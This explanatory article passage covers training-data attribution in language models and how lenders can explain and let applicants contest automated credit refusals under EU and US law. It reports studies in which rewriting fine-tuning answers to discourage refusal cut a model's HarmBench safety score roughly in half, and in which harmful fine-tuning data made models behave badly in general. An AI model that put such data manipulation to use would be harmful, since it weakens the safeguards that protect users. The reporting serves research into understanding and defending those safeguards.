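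A training document can influence a model's output without stating the fact in it. Sindlinger and colleagues describe earlier work in which language models learned the unusual phrase pattern of "a beautiful five days", apparently from related constructions, after researchers had removed every example of it. A benchmark that accepts only documents stating the fact will count documents with this indirect influence as errors.

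### Deleting the selected records or rewriting them

If a score correctly predicts a record's influence, giving the highest-scoring records more weight should strengthen the behaviour and deleting them should weaken it. In September 2026, Luo, Wang and colleagues tested this on four open language models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters (*From Reweighting to Rewriting*). The behaviour was abstention, where a model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They ranked the fine-tuning examples with EK-FAC, selected 2.5% from either end of the ranking, and retrained with those examples doubled in weight or deleted.

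The effects were weak and inconsistent, and some were opposite to the prediction. Varying the weight did not help. Luo and colleagues then kept the questions in the same examples but replaced the answers with either refusals or attempts to answer. This moved the models' abstention rate in the intended direction, and by more than when the researchers rewrote randomly chosen examples.

They repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests, using the 7-billion-parameter model. These are its scores on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, where a higher score is safer and the unaltered training data gave 0.841:

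| Change to the selected examples | Predicted to strengthen refusal | Predicted to weaken refusal | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double the weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Rewrite to encourage refusal | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite to discourage refusal | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Doubling the weight had the opposite of both predicted effects, and deleting random examples lowered the score more than deleting those with the highest influence. Rewriting the answers to discourage refusal was the only change that had a large effect. Rewriting random examples also did a lot of damage, almost as much on one other safety test as rewriting the selected ones (0.346 against 0.334), so the selection explains only part of the effect.

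Luo and colleagues conclude that the scores identify examples that influence a behaviour, even when changing the examples' weight doesn't reveal that influence. But changing a behaviour by giving an example a new answer doesn't show that the original example produced it, because the new answer can teach the model something the old one never did. Deleting the example is a closer test, and the scores failed it.

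Deletion works better when the relevant records are numerous and distinctive. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on data in which half the examples were harmful, such as bad medical advice, which made the models behave badly in general. Removing the highest-ranked examples and retraining substantially reduced the bad behaviour. Using a single output as the query tends to bring up records with similar wording, so their method traces the activity of an internal pattern that represents a trait, such as "evil", instead of the probability of one particular text. A simplified version that only compares records with this pattern scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with 1,161 seconds for an influence function.

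### Matching the text of an answer

OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches the training data of the institute's open language models for passages that match parts of an answer word for word. A match proves that the passage was in the data, which no influence score can do, but it doesn't show that training on the passage caused the model to produce the matching text.

Suppose a model answers that late payments make a loan risky, and the search finds one web page with exactly that sentence. Thousands of other pages may contain the same point in different words. If so, deleting the matching page would leave the answer unchanged, and the search would miss the pages from which the model learned the point. A common phrase can also match hundreds of pages that are unrelated to why the model gave its answer.

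*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, November 2026) compares the rankings from 12 methods on seven fine-tuned language models. Methods that used gradients gave largely different rankings from methods that used shared words or similar meaning. Word matching often selected records only because they contained the same standard instructions. Schoenegger and Roth did not test which rankings were right, but their results are a reason not to use a text search in place of an influence estimate to save computation.

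Word matching seems to find more influential training records when a model took facts from them, and a gradient-based method when it took style. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) reverse the usual calculation by adjusting a model slightly towards and away from a generated text, then looking for the training passages whose loss changes most. To compare methods, they trained the original model for one more step on each method's top passages and measured the relative change in the probability of the generated text. For sentences about facts, the single best word match changed it by 159%, compared with 134% for their own method. For passages in a literary style, the top 20 word matches changed it by 104%, compared with 471% for their own method.

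Word matching has an advantage in the factual setting, since training on a nearly identical sentence makes a sentence more likely. Berdoz and colleagues also ran a stricter check, in which they deleted the selected passages and retrained the model from scratch. In the literary setting, deleting the new method's selections raised the loss more than deleting the word matches did, but they could run this check on only four generated texts.

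### Access to the data and the model

The choice of method often depends on what an analyst can get hold of:

| Method | Training data | Model | Further needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf records and forest weights | Yes | The trees | The resample each tree used |
| Leave-one-out | Yes | Not its internals | The training program, and one retraining per record |
| LeafInfluence and BoostIn | Yes | The trees | The loss and training settings |
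| EK-FAC and TRAK | Yes | The weights | Gradients for the training records |
| Following the training run | Yes | Saved stages of training | The order of the records, the learning rates and the optimiser's settings |
| MAGIC | Yes | The starting weights | A way to replay the whole run exactly |
| Text matching | Yes | Only its output | A searchable index of the data |

Every method in the table requires the training data. Someone who can only submit cases to a model and read its outputs can still test input features and search for counterfactuals, but can't trace an output to training records. Open weights alone aren't enough for that, because computing the gradient for a training record requires the record.

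A lender has its own records and can usually retrain a tree model in seconds, so leave-one-out is practical for any record that an applicant or an auditor disputes. The lender should keep the exact version of the data, the training program and the random seed for each model it uses. Without them, a retrained model may differ from the original for reasons unrelated to the deleted record. The first step is to retrain on the unaltered data and check that our applicant still gets 0.60.

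## Using traced reasons to review or contest a decision

A trace of the 0.60 may go to the loan officer who checks the model's output and to the applicant. The officer has to decide whether to follow the model, and the applicant has to decide what to do about a refusal. Even an entirely accurate trace can fail to help either of them decide.

### Whether attributions help reviewers

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested attributions on 37 people, five of them professional fraud analysts. Most of the researchers work at Feedzai, which makes fraud-detection software. The participants reviewed 3,735 cases from five datasets on card fraud, lending, income and maternal health. Alongside the model's risk score, they usually saw a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley scores and a few short sentences that a program generated from those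 scores. They then chose "risk" or "no risk" and rated their own confidence and the clarity of the explanation.

The charts used eight versions of the Shapley value, which differ in what replaces a missing feature. The table shows odds ratios, where a ratio of 1 means no change from seeing no explanation for accuracy and confidence, and average for clarity. The last column shows how often the fast program behind the charts chose the same top feature as a slower, more careful calculation.

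| What replaces a missing feature | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity | Same top feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 | 90% |
| The feature's average | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 | 83% |
| Any value in a set range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 | 86% |
| Values from random records (marginal) | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 | 80% |
| The same, but each feature drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 | 82% |
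| Values from similar records (conditional) | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 | 63% |
| Values from a counterfactual | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 | 53% |
| Values from records with chosen outputs | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 | 90% |

No version changed accuracy by more than the margin of error. Confidence rose most clearly with the conditional, counterfactual and average-value versions. The first two raised it most, and their top feature was also most often wrong by their own definitions.

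The study was too small to rule out a useful gain in accuracy, with only about 400 reviews per version. For a reviewer who would otherwise be right 80% of the time, the margin of error with the most favourable version runs from about 76% to 87%. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also warn of automation bias, meaning too much reliance on a machine. Higher confidence without higher accuracy is a reason to worry about this, but the study didn't measure whether explanations made people more likely to follow a wrong score.

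Standard quality tests did not predict which explanations people would find clear or reassuring. The zero baseline did best on the deletion test, but people found it the most confusing. The version that used records with chosen outputs did best on the insertion test and concentrated its scores on the fewest features, but was the second most confusing. A faithful explanation can still be hard to read, so these results don't count against the tests.

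Explanations have helped reviewers in other settings. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024), Senoner and colleagues gave factory workers and radiologists heatmaps that marked suspicious areas of an image. The factory workers' median error rate was a fifth of that of workers who had the same kind of AI support without heatmaps. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues had 731 people solve mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations made people less likely to accept the AI's wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer easier to check.

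In both studies, people could check whether the AI was right by looking where the explanation pointed. But a loan officer can't tell from a file whether the applicant will repay, and a chart showing that late payments added 0.20 only breaks down a score the officer already has. The trace is more useful as a list of entries to verify. An officer who asks the bank about the late payment may learn that it was another person's and was recorded in the applicant's file by mistake.

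### Changing the result or showing that it was wrong

An applicant who accepts the 0.60 wants to know what to change to get a loan next time. Researchers call this recourse, and a counterfactual can help with it. An applicant who thinks the lender got it wrong needs evidence of an error instead. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) sets out what would count as such evidence.

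Let *x* be the applicant's true features, *p*(*x*) the true share of defaults among people with those features, and τ the lender's cut-off. The lender knows only the recorded features, $\tilde x$, and the model's estimate, $\hat p$. The two rules are therefore

$$\text{lender's policy: refuse if } p(x) > \tau, \qquad \text{what it does: refuse if } \hat p(\tilde x) > \tau.$$

If these give different answers, the decision is wrong by the lender's own standard. A refusal is also wrong, in a stronger sense, if the applicant would have repaid, but nobody can check that at the time.

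People often hope to find errors by comparing an explanation with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a conflict with even a correct common-sense rule shows only that the model is wrong somewhere near the case. The model described earlier gives a risk of 0.40 at a debt ratio of 0.45 but 0.50 at a ratio of 0.40. If less debt never means more risk, at least one of those estimates is wrong, but the applicant's own risk estimate of 0.40 may be right. Similarly, a counterfactual may show that the lender would approve somebody almost identical to a rejected applicant. If the two people deserve the same decision, the mistake could be the approval.

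The proofs cover counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors. Anchors looks for conditions under which the model's decision almost always stays the same for cases near the one being explained. Freiesleben and colleagues mention Shapley values only in passing, but the argument extends to them easily because the formula for Shapley values uses the model's outputs and not the true risk *p*.

A conflict with common sense can still be evidence of an error, so it is a fair reason to ask for a review. The argument also leaves out ethical and legal objections. If a decision path tests an applicant's sex where the law forbids it, the path itself is grounds for a challenge.

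### Evidence that can overturn a refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision: wrong feature values, equally good models that disagree, and relevant facts the model never received. For our applicant, with a cut-off of 0.15, they lead to different results:

| Evidence | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The late payment belongs to a stranger | 0.10 | Approve |
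| The true income is 3,000, so debt is low | 0.20 | Refuse |
| Other, equally good models | Almost always above 0.15 | Refuse |
| Proof that the applicant kept a steady job | 0.10 in the job-loss story, 0.60 in the late-payment story | Depends on which story is true |

An applicant's strongest evidence against a decision is a wrong feature value that changes the decision when corrected, because a lender that trusts its model can hardly reject the corrected output. To find such an error, applicants need to see the values the lender used. Freiesleben and colleagues also want applicants to be able to run the model on a limited number of alternative values. Lenders may object that this reveals how the model works.

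Disagreement between models matters because developers make many arbitrary choices, such as the random seed. Suppose the same training process could have produced many equally good models, and the lender has no reason to prefer the one it uses. For a given applicant, only one decision is correct, so

$$P(\text{wrong decision}) \ge \min(\text{share of models that approve},\ \text{share that refuse}).$$

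Of the 20 people with late payments and low debt, four defaulted. If the training program estimates their risk from 20 random draws from these records, with repeats allowed, it draws three or fewer defaults 41% of the time. The estimate is then 0.15 or less, and the model approves. Such a model therefore has at least a 41% chance of deciding wrongly about someone in this group. For our applicant, whose group had 12 defaults, fewer than one model in 10,000 would approve, so disagreement between models does not help.

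The formula doesn't show which decision is wrong, so disagreement between the models is a better reason for a careful second look than for automatic approval. Agreement doesn't prove a decision right, because models trained on the same faulty records can make the same error. To keep the comparison fair, the lender should choose the set of models without looking at the applicant's features.

Facts the model never received are harder to assess. The lender has no column for job loss, so it can't rerun the model with proof of a steady job. The applicant has to persuade the lender that the proof matters, ideally with records showing how often late payers who kept their jobs defaulted. Applicants also tend to volunteer only the facts that help them.

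Freiesleben and colleagues prove that using more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, provided the predictions are as good as the evidence allows. This holds for a cut-off of 0.5 but not for every cut-off. Suppose 100 applicants each have a 0.12 risk of default, and the lender's cut-off is between 0.12 and 0.20. The lender approves them all, and 12 default. New evidence then shows that half of them have a risk of 0.04 and half a risk of 0.20. The lender now approves 50 people, of whom two default, and refuses 50, of whom 40 would have repaid. That makes 42 wrong decisions instead of 12.

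The lender is still better off, because a cut-off of 0.15 implies that a default costs it almost six times as much as losing a good customer. More evidence therefore helps the lender on average, but it can leave more creditworthy people without a loan.

### What the law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone. The leading case on explanations is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the EU decided in 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The credit company later gave her information that suggested her credit was very good.

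The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form that let her understand which data the company had used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because people need an explanation they can use to contest the decision. A company that claims a trade secret must disclose the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

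Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions made using the output of certain high-risk systems. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, anyone significantly harmed by such a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry, notes that high-risk uses include assessing a person's creditworthiness but not detecting financial fraud. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right, so it matters most when a person makes the final decision and the GDPR's right doesn't apply.

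Article 86 formally took effect on 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general start date. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, but did not postpone Article 86. The regulation also exempts most systems already in use when the classification rules begin to apply, unless their design changes significantly. It is unsettled whether anyone can use the right under Article 86 before those rules apply. A lender could argue that nobody can, and an applicant could reply that the legislators deliberately left the date of Article 86 alone.

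Article 18 of the EU's Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) gives consumers rights whenever an assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. They can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing, respond to it, and request a review. The directive requires national laws to apply the article from 20 November 2026.

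In the US, Regulation B requires lenders to give refused applicants the specific, principal reasons for the refusal, or to tell them they can request them. Stating that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. The official commentary adds that the reasons must relate to factors the lender scored, and that listing more than four is unlikely to help.

The commentary also accepts two ways of choosing the reasons for a scored application. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for those at or just above the pass mark. For a model that adds up separate points for each feature, marginal Shapley values give exactly these comparisons when the background records come from the corresponding group. With conditional Shapley values, the lender could list payday loans as a reason even though the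 model does not use them, which the commentary rules out.

These are the most likely answers to whether each kind of trace would meet each law:

| Law | Decision path | Attribution | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Probably, if it is short and in plain words | Unsettled, since scores alone don't explain the procedure | Possibly enough |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Only with an account of the system's role | Only with an account of the system's role | Unsettled, even with that account |
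| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Only with an account of the risks | Unsettled, even with that account | Probably not alone |
| Regulation B | Yes, if it includes every principal reason | Yes for models that add up points, unsettled for others | Not alone, because it can omit a principal reason |

The GDPR entry for counterfactuals has the firmest support, because the Court said that, for credit profiling like this, a national court could find it sufficient to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. But a counterfactual is not evidence that the decision was wrong, so an explanation may satisfy the law without giving the applicant grounds for a challenge. The applicant's separate right to see their data and check that it is correct partly addresses this problem.

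Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may also entitle people to learn how much the outputs of equally good models differ and to test alternative inputs. The Court did not decide either point in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. In its position paper *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC asks for guidelines that would require explanations to help people recognise possible breaches of the law.

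### Writing a statement of reasons

A lender can avoid claiming more than its trace supports by writing the statement in this order:

1. Recompute the input features from the source records, and list the values the model received.
2. State the decision, the cut-off, and the part that the model, other rules and any staff played.
3. Give the main reasons, using only features that the deciding model reads. For US applicants, choose them by a method that Regulation B accepts.
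4. Describe the effect of a change only after running the model on that change.
5. Use "raised the estimate" for what the model did, and avoid "caused" or "will make you more likely to repay".
6. Explain how to correct an entry, add evidence and reach a reviewer who has the power to change the decision.

For our applicant, the statement could read:

> We refused your application because our model estimated a 60% risk of default, and we lend only when the estimate is 15% or lower. No other rule or member of staff affected the decision. The model used two facts, which together raised the estimate: your credit file shows late payments, and your monthly debt payments of 900 are high compared with your recorded income of 2,000. Without the late payments, the estimate would have been 10% and we would have approved the loan. With low debt but the same late payments, it would have been 20% and we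 would still have refused. These figures describe our current model, which we may update before you apply again. They do not predict how a change would affect your ability to repay. If either fact is wrong, or if we should know something else about your finances, you can send us the evidence. A loan officer who can reverse the decision will review it.

The letter leaves out the Shapley values, because an applicant could easily mistake them for the effects of correcting each entry.
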